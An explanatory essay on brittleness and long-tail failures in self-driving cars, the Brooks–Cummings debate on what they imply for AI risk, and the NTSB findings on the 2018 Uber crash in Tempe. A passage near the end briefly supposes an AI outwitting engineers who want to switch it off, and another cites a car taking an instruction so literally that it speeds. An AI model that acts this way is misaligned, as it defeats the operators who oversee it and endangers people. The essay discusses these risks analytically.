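# Rare failures of self-driving cars as evidence about the risks of brittle AI

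## How a self-driving system works, and what brittleness and the long tail mean

In a self-driving car, software does some or all of the driving, using data from cameras and other sensors. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) begins its history in 1989 with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a vehicle along roads using camera and laser images. Google's project followed in 2009 and later became Waymo. Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by the time the company published *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

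Much of the software in these cars is learned, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Self-driving cars were among the first learned systems used in public where a mistake could kill someone, and their failures in unusual situations became a common example in arguments about AI. Some people conclude that an AI system can be dangerous simply because it is unreliable, even if it is not very intelligent. Others take the same failures as a reason not to worry.

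### Driver assistance and automated driving

The word "self-driving" covers two quite different products. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the main engineering standard on the subject, lists "self-driving" among the terms to avoid. It sorts car features into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation with no limits on where it works). The levels depend on who does the driving task, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

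At Levels 1 and 2, the software is a driver assistance system: it does part of this task, while a human driver does the rest and supervises throughout. At Levels 3 to 5, the software does the whole task, and the standard uses the term "automated driving system" only for these levels. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, makes the same distinction. A Level 3 system may prompt a person in the car to take over, but it must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the prompt. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop by itself.

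A driving feature's level depends on the role its designers give the human, however capable the software is. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer, brake, change lanes and cross junctions along a whole route through city traffic, but it is still a Level 2 system with a responsible driver (TechSpot, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, 2026). Tesla's fine print requires even the 93-year-old driver in one of its advertisements to watch the road (Osmonbekov, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, 2026). Tesla renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, but still uses the old name in the United States (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026).

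The distinction affects what counts as a failure. Under the SAE standard, a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. If a Level 2 feature briefly lapses because of its design limits, for example by losing track of a lane marking, the standard does not class the lapse as a system failure, because the human is responsible for handling such lapses.

Almost every automated driving system works only in certain conditions, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Engineers call these conditions its operational design domain. One Level 4 service might run only inside a mapped city centre. A Level 3 feature might work only in freeway traffic jams and have to hand the driving back when the traffic clears. But the domain is described in words, which are much less detailed than the world. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch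 and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the car-parts supplier Bosch, gives the example of a single junction. An engineer can list its lanes, lights and likely road users, but not every combination of lighting, weather, colour and texture that a camera might record there. So a car can meet something nobody planned for even while it stays inside its domain.

### One object's path through the system

Suppose a Level 4 car is travelling at 40 km/h when someone on an electric scooter comes out of a side street. In the traditional design, a chain of separate modules determines how the car responds to the rider.

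A self-driving system starts with its sensors. Cameras record colour and texture, so they can capture the wording on a sign or the colour of a traffic light, but glare and darkness degrade their images. Lidar uses laser light to measure the shape and distance of objects in three dimensions, by day or night, but its measurements become sparse at long range. Radar measures distance and speed well even in rain and fog. It measures direction less precisely, and it sometimes returns "ghost" echoes of objects that are not there (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024, *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*). Waymo uses all three so that each can cover for the others, and adds a detailed map, while Tesla relies on cameras.

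The perception module turns these measurements into a list of objects. A neural network, trained on many images in which people have marked and named the objects, draws a box around the rider and attaches a label and a confidence score. A tracker then links this box to the one in the previous image, so that the system can treat the rider as a single moving object with a speed and a direction. Many trackers use classical mathematics. A Kalman filter estimates where the box should appear next and corrects the estimate using the new detection, while a matching algorithm works out which box belongs to which object. Kapse notes that learned trackers are more accurate but often slower.

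Next, a prediction module projects the rider's path several seconds ahead. The simplest version assumes constant speed; learned versions also use the layout of the street and the recent movements of everyone on it. The planning module chooses a manoeuvre, here slowing down to let the rider pass, then searches possible paths for the one with the lowest penalty score, which can combine collision risk, comfort and distance. Programmers have traditionally written most of this module by hand. Finally, a control module converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands. At this speed, the whole chain has to finish in under 90 milliseconds, by Kapse's figure, and the car travels about a metre in that time.

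If a part fails or the car leaves its operational design domain, a Level 4 system performs a fallback, such as switching on the hazard lights, pulling over to the shoulder and stopping. Fleet operators also employ people who can advise a car remotely when its software is uncertain. Both remedies work only if the software detects that something is wrong, and neural networks are weak at this. Abrecht and colleagues report that the networks' confidence scores are typically poor indicators of how often the networks are right, and become even less reliable when the input is unfamiliar.

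An error in one module also affects later modules, even when they work as programmed. Cummings (2021) explains in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* that once the software has classified an animal like a tiger, it can apply a rule, such as stopping for animals in the road. A wrong label can therefore lead to the wrong rule. Electric scooters are missing from many of the datasets that engineers use to train detectors, and Abrecht and colleagues expect such detectors to class a scooter rider as a pedestrian. If the rule for pedestrians assumes walking pace, the car will plan around a place that the scooter has already left.

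### What end-to-end learning changes

For years, self-driving systems usually fed the output of learned perception models into hand-written planning code, but this division is now disappearing. In end-to-end driving, a single trained model takes in sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, date the commercial shift to this approach to 2024, when version 12 of Tesla's software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one neural network.

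Developers commonly train such a model in two stages. In the first, it learns to copy recorded human driving. This works well in ordinary traffic but badly in emergencies, because the recordings contain few of them. A small steering error can also put the car in a position that no driver in the recordings was ever in, where its next error is likely to be larger. To address these problems, the second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out actions, largely in simulation, and receives rewards for safe and smooth results. Developers can simulate as many sudden cut-ins and strange roadworks as they want.

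"End-to-end" has become a loose term, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes, and many systems called end-to-end keep some internal structure. Waymo trains its model as a whole, but the model still produces an explicit list of objects and a road layout, according to *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A separate layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it. NVIDIA pairs a learned driver with a conventional one and switches to the conventional one when confidence drops.

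Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warned of the risks of rivals' single end-to-end systems in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in that warning, but the underlying engineering complaint, that it is hard to find out why one large network made a bad decision, is widespread. Nebot and Berrio Perez are more hopeful, arguing that models trained on driving from very large fleets cope better with novel situations because their training data includes so many. Either way, gaps in an end-to-end system's training data can spoil its decisions as well as its recognition. Earlier systems responded to a stop sign by following a rule that an engineer could read and correct, whereas an end-to-end system learns the response from examples too.

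### Brittleness and distribution shift

Brittleness is the tendency of a system that works well in familiar conditions to fail sharply when conditions change a little. Cummings defines it as an algorithm's inability to adapt to "conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". Her driving examples include snow covering part of a lane marking and a branch hanging across a traffic sign. A human driver fills in the missing part from experience, almost without noticing, but a network that has learned to match visual patterns to labels may find no match.

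Abrecht and colleagues use "brittleness" more narrowly, for cases where a change that doesn't affect the meaning of a scene produces a large change in the output. In one experiment they cite, adding a guitar to a picture of a monkey led a network to detect a person. Brittleness can also show up as flicker. Over a second of video in which almost nothing changes, a detector may find an object, lose it and find it again, and the tracker then has to combine the separate detections into one moving object.

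Cummings wrote that machine learning lacked the human ability to reason from context, and she did not expect that to change in the foreseeable future. Her prediction has only partly held up. Waymo now uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, to interpret unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the model can prompt the car to turn round or go another way, even if the lane beside it is clear. But Waymo also reports that such models are too slow for real-time control, so faster networks still do that work.

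Much brittleness comes from an assumption built into machine learning, that the inputs a system meets in use will resemble its training data in kind and in proportion. A difference between those inputs and the training data is called a distribution shift. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman imagines a car trained on data from dry roads and wet ones. A road that is still damp after rain is between the two, and the software may arbitrarily treat it as either. A frozen or flooded road is far outside both, so the training gives the software no basis for any response. Shifts also occur after the engineers have finished, as fashions change, sensors age and scooters appear. A manufacturer can also cause a shift by fitting a different camera, even if the world stays the same.

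### Edge cases and the long tail

Engineers have never agreed on a definition of "edge case." Rahmani and colleagues adopt a definition that covers situations that are novel or rare but will still come up often enough across a full fleet to need specific design attention. Some authors reserve the term for a single extreme condition, such as very poor visibility, and use "corner case" for an awkward combination of ordinary conditions, such as moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and sudden braking. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, defines an edge case more simply as anything scarce or missing in the training data, whether or not a person would find it strange.

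He goes further and holds that every mistake an automated car makes, apart from equipment faults, is by definition an edge case. This broader claim is of little use for prediction because it identifies edge cases only after the car has failed. His basic definition is still right for learned systems, and his best example shows why.

A self-driving car comes to a stop sign on a pole, and a person has a hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain this combination. The two scenes differ in small clues, such as a high-visibility vest or where the foot of the pole rests. Roadworks would show that the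 person is a worker, but they may be out of sight round the corner. The scenes are even harder to tell apart if the perception module passes on only boxes and labels, because "person" and "stop sign" describe both equally well.

"Rare" can therefore mean rare in the world or rare in the data, and a situation is often one but not the other. Koopman's team once tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction sites. Yellow raincoats and road workers are common in the world. By contrast, a car cutting across three lanes of a freeway is unusual on the road, but a simulator can produce it thousands of times.

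Standard training gives rare situations little weight because it adjusts a network to reduce its average error over all its examples, counting each equally. A situation that supplies ten examples out of ten million carries a millionth of the weight, so the network can get it wrong every time with almost no effect on the average. Safety engineers, by contrast, calculate risk as exposure multiplied by severity, so a rare event that kills can matter as much as a frequent one that dents a bumper. Developers can narrow this gap by repeating rare examples or giving them extra weight, but this may slightly reduce accuracy on common ones, and it helps only with situations that somebody has thought of.

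Driving involves too many kinds of situation for anyone to think of them all. The long tail is the many kinds that are individually rare but together common enough to matter. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 such kinds and that a car meets each once in 100 million miles. It will then meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average, and improving how it handles any single kind will barely help. Koopman compares collecting data on this tail to studying a lottery by buying a million tickets. The sample will probably not include a jackpot, which is the outcome that matters most. Test driving can miss rare situations in the same way, which limits what it can prove.

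Developers once hoped that enough data would eventually cover every situation. Koopman thinks the industry has quietly given up that hope. He also suspects that end-to-end training makes bad behavior harder to remove once a system has learned it. He sees the practical question as whether engineers can catch enough of the tail for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

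## Two opposite conclusions drawn from unreliable self-driving cars

Researchers who think driverless cars are far from reliable have drawn opposite conclusions about AI in general. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), concluded that any threat from human-level AI must be a long way off, because AI cannot yet even drive. Cummings and others concluded that AI is already dangerous, because companies are putting AI that does not yet work reliably in charge of cars and other things that can kill people.

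### Brooks's case for reassurance

Brooks was responding to Elon Musk, who had forecast that within a year a million Teslas would drive so reliably that nobody in them would need to pay attention. Brooks predicted that the number of driverless Tesla taxis carrying paying passengers on ordinary streets at the end of 2020 would be zero, and it was. He then turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. His argument has four steps:

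1. A machine with human-level general intelligence could drive a car at least as well as a person can.
2. Driving takes much less than general intelligence. It is a "lower bound" on it, and in his view a very low one.
3. Cars that can drive anywhere without help are 30 to 50 years away.
4. AGI is therefore at least that far away, and nobody can yet say anything sensible about what threat it might pose.

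The figure of 30 to 50 years came from Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project and then founded his own company. Brooks trusted it because Urmson built self-driving cars and was enthusiastic about them. If Urmson was right, many AI forecasts looked far too early. At a 2018 conference on human-level AI, 37% of those surveyed expected human-level AI within five to ten years. Eighteen people interviewed for a book on AI gave an average date of 2099, with Brooks, one of the eighteen, answering 2200.

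One reader objected that Urmson had meant something else, quoting another interview from that spring in which Urmson predicted small deployments within five years, after which the technology would "phase in over the next 30 to 50 years". That sounds like an estimate of how long driverless cars will take to spread, and the time it takes to replace the world's cars is weak evidence about when a machine will first have the skill to drive. Brooks disagreed, insisting that Urmson was talking about cars that can go anywhere. The quoted words fit the reader's interpretation better.

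Other readers suggested that cities could rebuild roads to suit the cars. Brooks agreed that they probably would, but thought it irrelevant. He replied that AGI cannot come before self-driving cars, because an AGI can do everything a driver can. A machine that can't learn to drive is less general than a person, and so isn't AGI.

This reply makes the link between driving and AGI true by definition, because a machine then counts as AGI only once it has every human skill. But the definition doesn't show that AI is dangerous only once it is AGI. A machine might acquire a dangerous skill decades before it could drive, and Brooks's argument wouldn't help us predict it.

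### Limited service and driving anywhere

The estimate of 30 to 50 years applied to Level 5, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere. Brooks expected limited services sooner, in mapped areas where a car that couldn't handle a situation could stop. He had published dated forecasts at the start of 2018 and has scored them every January since. One was that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032, even within a restricted area.

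In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Brooks concedes that Waymo has a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he forecast, eight years earlier than he predicted. He doesn't count the forecast as simply wrong, because Waymo's cars call on remote staff when they get stuck. He says they do this every few miles, but outsiders can't check that because the companies don't publish the figure.

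Brooks's most telling evidence is an incident outside his house in November 2025. A delivery driver was handling a nine-foot load behind a truck on a steep, narrow street when an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked straight at the car until it backed away. It tried twice more before turning and driving back up the hill. He suspects that a remote worker had told it to turn back.

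Whether such help disqualifies a service from Level 4 is debatable, since the remote worker advises while the software still steers and brakes. Brooks also didn't mention remote help in 2019, when he set three conditions for a real driverless taxi. It had to have no safety driver, share ordinary streets with human drivers, and let members of the public pay for rides and choose where to go. Waymo now largely meets these conditions, but it doesn't take passengers everywhere a normal taxi would, which Brooks also wanted.

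Later in 2026, Brooks relaxed his standard in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* and agreed to count services with remote help. He still declared, eighteen months early, that he had correctly predicted driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He expected Waymo to be in ten by the end of 2026. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) reports that it was in 15 metropolitan areas by November, which is more than Brooks expected but still far fewer than 50.

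Brooks was therefore too pessimistic about limited service. He may still be right about cars that can drive anywhere (Level 5), because no company claims to have reached that level and his 30 to 50 years end between 2049 and 2069.

### Famous theorems before roadworks

If driving takes only a small part of human intelligence, machines should have mastered it well before the hardest things people do, but they didn't. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checkers the next day. OpenAI had already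 released a solution to another famous problem, Navier-Stokes, in September.

Nine days before the Riemann announcement, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept driving into construction zones. Potter also mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to get past police who were holding back traffic.

Brooks had worried about roadworks for years. In an earlier essay, *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, he described leaving his garage to find that construction had closed the only street he could legally turn into, so he ended up driving the wrong way down a one-way street. He wondered whether empty driverless cars would break the law as he had, or pile up at the junction. In California, driverless cars did something worse and drove into the closed area.

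Brooks was right about how hard driving is, but wrong to treat it as a guide to everything else. One reason may be that failed attempts do less harm in mathematics than in driving. A system looking for a proof can fail many times in private, and a computer can check the attempt that works. A car has a fraction of a second to decide, usually with nobody to check the decision, and its failures happen on public roads. A machine's best work can therefore be brilliant even if the machine isn't dependable enough to drive.

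The comparison is limited because Claude and Waymo's software are different systems built for different purposes, and the proof doesn't show how well Claude would drive if trained to. A defender of Brooks could also rightly point out that no machine yet does everything a person can, so AGI in his sense has not arrived. But that is less comforting than it was in 2019, because some dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, may turn out to be more like mathematics than like driving.

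### The case that unreliable AI is already dangerous

The rival argument starts from the claim that a machine, clever or not, can do serious harm if people give it control of something dangerous, so it doesn't depend on a forecast of human-level AI. Learned systems fail in ways that their developers don't foresee, but companies are deploying them widely anyway. Harm will therefore grow unless somebody tests, monitors and regulates these systems.

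Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) made an early version of this argument in *Rise of Concerns about AI*. Thomas Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading society of AI researchers, and Eric Horvitz was a senior scientist at Microsoft. Several famous people had recently warned that superintelligent machines might threaten humanity. Dietterich and Horvitz judged the risk of losing control of machine intelligence to be "very small and far in the future", though still worth studying. They doubted that AI could start a runaway process of designing ever smarter versions of itself, because there are known limits on how efficiently algorithms can learn and reason.

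Yet they also warned about computers that control weapons, financial markets or equipment for making biological molecules. Without careful human oversight, they wrote, such a system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". They urged researchers to concentrate on five nearer problems:

- bugs, including bad behaviour by learned systems in situations nobody foresaw
- cyberattacks on AI systems
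- instructions taken too literally, as when a car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible drives at 125 miles per hour
- control that passes suddenly between a machine and a person who hasn't been paying attention
- effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth

Engineers already knew how to test the software in aircraft autopilots and spacecraft to a high standard, but Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that guaranteeing the behaviour of a system that had learned from data was still a technical challenge. Their essay is a call for research and contains no measurements of how often AI systems fail.

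In her 2021 article, Cummings gave a reason to expect such failures to continue. She ranked driving decisions by how much uncertainty they involve. Staying in lane, the least uncertain, is a skill. Stopping at a stop sign means following a rule, recognising a half-hidden sign takes knowledge, and interpreting several contradictory signs takes expert judgment. She argued that machine learning does well at staying in lane and gets worse as the uncertainty rises.

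One of her examples is a 2017 collision in Las Vegas. A truck driver reversed slowly towards a driverless shuttle, expecting it to back up as a human driver would, but it stayed where it was. She presents this as a failure to understand another driver's intentions. However, the shuttle could not drive in reverse, so better understanding alone would not have moved it out of the way.

Cummings also rated driverless cars on NASA's nine-level scale of technological readiness. She placed them at level 6, meaning that developers had demonstrated a prototype in relevant conditions, such as sunny, well-marked streets. Level 7 requires realistic conditions, which she took to include snow, low sun and faded lane markings. She concluded that AI should not run safety-critical systems without significant human oversight. Her evidence for the danger of confusing the two levels is cost overruns in US military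 programmes, not accidents. Her rating is also partly out of date, since Waymo now runs a commercial service in many cities, though its cars still have trouble with roadworks.

### Cummings's five lessons

Cummings joined NHTSA as senior safety adviser in late 2021. Afterwards she drew five lessons for AI in general, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023):

1. Replacing drivers moves human error from the road into the code. She blames software for several crashes, including one in 2022 in which a TuSimple truck hit a concrete barrier.
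2. AI failures are hard to predict. Cars from many manufacturers sometimes brake hard for no obvious reason, and by May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about this from owners of two Tesla models.
3. Estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgment. In June 2022 a Cruise robotaxi stopped in the middle of a left turn because it wrongly expected an oncoming car to turn, and the other car hit it.
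4. AI needs maintenance, because the world changes after training. In March 2023 a Cruise car hit an articulated bus after software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus.
5. A precaution that makes sense for one car can cause trouble for a city. Cars that stop when confused can block streets and fire engines, and a lost connection once left 20 Cruise cars in a single knot.

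These cases show that each kind of failure happens, but not how often, because Cummings doesn't compare the number of crashes and complaints with the number of miles driven. Her only comparison with human drivers is for rear-end collisions, which self-driving cars have at roughly twice the human rate. She links automotive AI to at least 25 deaths in the United States, but that total includes deaths involving driver assistance systems, which a human was supposed to be supervising.

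She also challenges a statistic popular with the industry, that drivers cause 94% of accidents. NHTSA's own report described the driver's error as only the last event in a chain, which might also include bad lighting or poor road design. The correction is fair, but removing the last event can still prevent the crash. Cummings sees clear advantages in using AI and calls demands for a ban or a pause irresponsible. She wants more government oversight, by officials who understand the technology.

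### From cars to everything else

Gary Marcus extended the argument beyond cars in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* (2023), written shortly after California allowed Cruise and Waymo to run robotaxis across San Francisco at all hours. He argued that the more complicated an activity is, the longer its tail of rare, unexpected cases. He expected automated doctors, automated psychiatrists and home robots to have the same problem as cars, and wanted researchers to look for new methods instead of simply adding data.

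As evidence, Marcus cited a car that got stuck in concrete and a group of ten that stalled in a busy street. The car in concrete is a good example of an edge case. The ten cars stalled because they had lost contact with their control centre, a communications failure that would have stopped them on an ordinary street too. Marcus also admitted that snow and rain had become less of a problem since 2016, so further work does help with some edge cases.

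A reader commenting on Brooks's post had anticipated the main objection to Marcus four years earlier. Most crashes come from a small number of common human mistakes, so a car that avoids those could crash less often than people do, even if it always fails in very rare situations. Anecdotes can't settle whether it does, because they leave out the miles on which nothing went wrong.

In *AI Accidents*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Arnold and Toner (2021) paid more attention to scale. Their report covers failures caused by unusual inputs, by goals that differ subtly from what the designers wanted, and by people's inability to monitor or control a system. It also lists conditions that make accidents more likely or more severe, such as commercial pressure, distracted users, machines that act too fast for anyone to intervene, and the number of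 copies in use. If every car in a fleet runs the same image-recognition software, one flaw could make any of them crash.

In one of the report's invented scenarios, a company updates its driverless taxis to brake when they detect a face close to the windscreen. City buses then start carrying advertisements with Bruce Springsteen's face, and the taxis cause thousands of collisions by braking beside the buses. Arnold and Toner say that their scenarios are fictional, though they base most of them on real incidents. The real accidents they list include self-driving crashes, wrongful arrests after mistaken face recognition, and a hospital algorithm biased against patients of colour. These are serious, but none is on the scale of the worst scenarios, one of which ends with China ordering a retaliatory strike. The report shows that the causes of such accidents exist, but the claim that they will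 produce disasters is still a prediction.

### Failure rate, exposure and severity

A simple formula makes it easier to see where the two sides disagree:

expected harm = failure rate × exposure × severity

Total harm is the failure rate (failures per mile or task) times exposure (the number of miles or tasks) times severity (the average harm per failure). Suppose a system fails once in every 1,000 tasks and people give it 10,000 tasks a year, so it fails about ten times a year. Now suppose engineers make it 100 times more reliable, and it becomes so popular that people give it 100 million tasks a year. It will then fail about 1,000 times a year. If failures are as severe as before, total harm has risen a hundredfold, even though each task is much safer.

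That sum leaves out the failures of the people the system replaces. If people used to do the same 100 million tasks and failed 5,000 times a year, the machine prevents 4,000 failures a year. So a count of crashes involving driverless cars can't show by itself whether the cars make roads more dangerous.

An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures happen together. If each of 1,000 cars stalls independently about once in 1,000 days, the city has to deal with roughly one stalled car a day. If a shared flaw instead stalls the whole fleet simultaneously once in 1,000 days, the average is the same, but ambulances may not get through that day. San Francisco had a mild version of this in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights and Waymo's cars sent more requests for remote help than its staff could promptly answer. Brooks saw the resulting jams as a warning of what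 might happen in an earthquake.

In the formula, weak capability raises the failure rate, which worries Cummings and Marcus, but it also rules out some of the most severe harms, because they take skill. A car that can't interpret traffic cones won't outwit engineers who want to switch it off. Misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that nobody intended, is a serious danger only when the system is competent. Brooks's reassurance about harms of this kind is therefore reasonable for the system that is failing, but it doesn't extend to a different AI that is good at something else.

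Exposure to failures also depends on how capable the system is. Few people would ride in a car that crashed every day, so a very unreliable system does little damage. A system that works well enough for people to rely on it, but still fails occasionally, can do more. Arnold and Toner point out that even sophisticated users can come to trust such systems implicitly. Total harm can therefore rise as the technology improves, and it will fall again only if reliability improves faster than use grows.

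The case for worrying about unreliable AI does not require AI to be stupid, although some who make it have written as if it did. In her IEEE Spectrum article, Cummings called people who claimed that machines could already outsmart humans "Chicken Littles". The Riemann proof has made that remark look dated, but her warning about unreliable systems still holds, because a system can prove a famous theorem and still make too many mistakes for the job it is given.

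Brooks held both views. A reader commenting on his 2019 post offered him a ride in a Tesla on Autopilot at 75 miles per hour to show him how far the technology had come. Brooks answered that good average performance doesn't show how a car will handle edge cases, and advised the reader to keep both hands on the wheel. In another reply, he worried about other drivers, who had never agreed to share the road with robots.

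## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: what investigators found

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Writers on AI have often used the crash as an example of a learned system encountering something missing from its training data. The crash is unusually well documented because the car recorded what its software detected, predicted and planned, while cameras filmed the road and the person in the driver's seat.

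The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It doesn't regulate cars or decide who is legally at fault.

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, which was still under development. Uber intended the system to do all the driving on routes the company had mapped in advance. During testing, an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if something went wrong.

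### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was heading north at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, on the second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. The road was dry and the streetlights were on. Herzberg was crossing from the median strip, on the car's left, at a place with no crosswalk. The car's radar first detected her when she was about 107 metres ahead. From then on, the log records how the software labelled her and the path it predicted for her.

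| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
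| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator turns the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

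The software never labelled her a pedestrian. The car slowed by about 6 mph during this time, but mainly because it was approaching a right turn on its route. The log doesn't show whether the gentle slowdown planned 0.2 seconds before impact ever began.

### Why the software predicted the wrong path

The software predicted an object's path from the object's previously tracked positions and a "goal" that depended on how it had labeled the object. For example, it usually gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

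Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history. One position isn't enough to calculate a speed, so the software treated Herzberg as stationary again almost every time it relabelled her. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. When the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the car, in the direction of traffic.

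These rules led to the plan at 1.5 seconds. Herzberg was now partly in the car's lane, so the software planned to steer around her on the right. That would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room to pass her.

Many accounts give a simpler explanation. It comes from the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, which says that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Fortune (2019) and Streetsblog California (2019) both quoted that sentence. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* went further and reported that the software could classify someone as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk.

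Uber's software could label a person a pedestrian anywhere, as Templeton (2019) explained in *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality*, correcting a mistake that his own earlier coverage had also made. The software could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but this gap did not affect Herzberg, because it never labelled her a pedestrian. Even without that goal, the software could use a pedestrian's measured speed to predict a crossing, provided that the label stayed the same.

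Templeton regards the lost tracking history as the real technical error, because labelling mistakes are common in self-driving cars and software can calculate that an object is moving into the car's lane without knowing what the object is. Templeton is mostly right, but the log suggests that the assumed goals mattered too. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds the software had some history, and it still predicted travel along the lane. That history covered only a fraction of a second, so the log doesn't show how much a longer one would have helped.

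Uber changed both rules after the crash. Its software now kept an object's history when the object's label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber then ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. It reported that the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before impact, and would have braked in time. The sensors had therefore collected enough information to save her. But this is weak evidence of how the new software would handle other situations, because Uber's engineers had six months to study this one.

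### Why the car did not brake hard

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software finally determined that Herzberg was in the car's path. Stopping was still barely possible, but Uber's emergency rules didn't allow it.

Uber had limited the car's automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s² (0.71 g), which could build up no faster than 5 m/s³ (a limit on jerk). If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software classed the situation as an emergency and delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second.

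Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. This fits an early press report, described in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona* (Meyer, 2018), that the system had detected Herzberg but had not reacted right away. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

After the delay, the software calculated whether braking within the limits could still prevent the collision. If it could, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If it couldn't, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a crash. This hand-coded rule had a kind of brittleness too, because two almost identical emergencies could produce very different responses, with the weaker braking in the worse case.

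At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and had about 22 metres to go. In an idealised calculation, stopping from speed *v* within distance *d* takes a steady deceleration of *v*²/2*d*, which here is about 8.5 m/s². That was above Uber's limit but within the car's ability, since police tests showed that it could average 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road.

The next table shows how fast the car would have been going at the point of impact if braking had started 1.2 seconds before the crash with no delay. Real brakes take a moment to respond, so the actual speeds would have been somewhat higher.

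| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What actually happened | 39 mph |
| Building up at 5 m/s³, Uber's jerk limit | about 35 mph |
| Building up at 20 m/s³, Uber's later jerk limit, to 7 m/s² | about 24 mph |
| 7 m/s² immediately | about 18 mph |
| 0.92 g immediately | stops about a metre short |

An impact at 18 mph has only about a fifth of the energy of one at 39 mph. But under Uber's jerk limit, deceleration would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the car had left before the impact. Unless Uber had also relaxed that limit, removing the one-second delay and letting the car brake to soften a crash would therefore have cut the impact speed by only about 4 mph.

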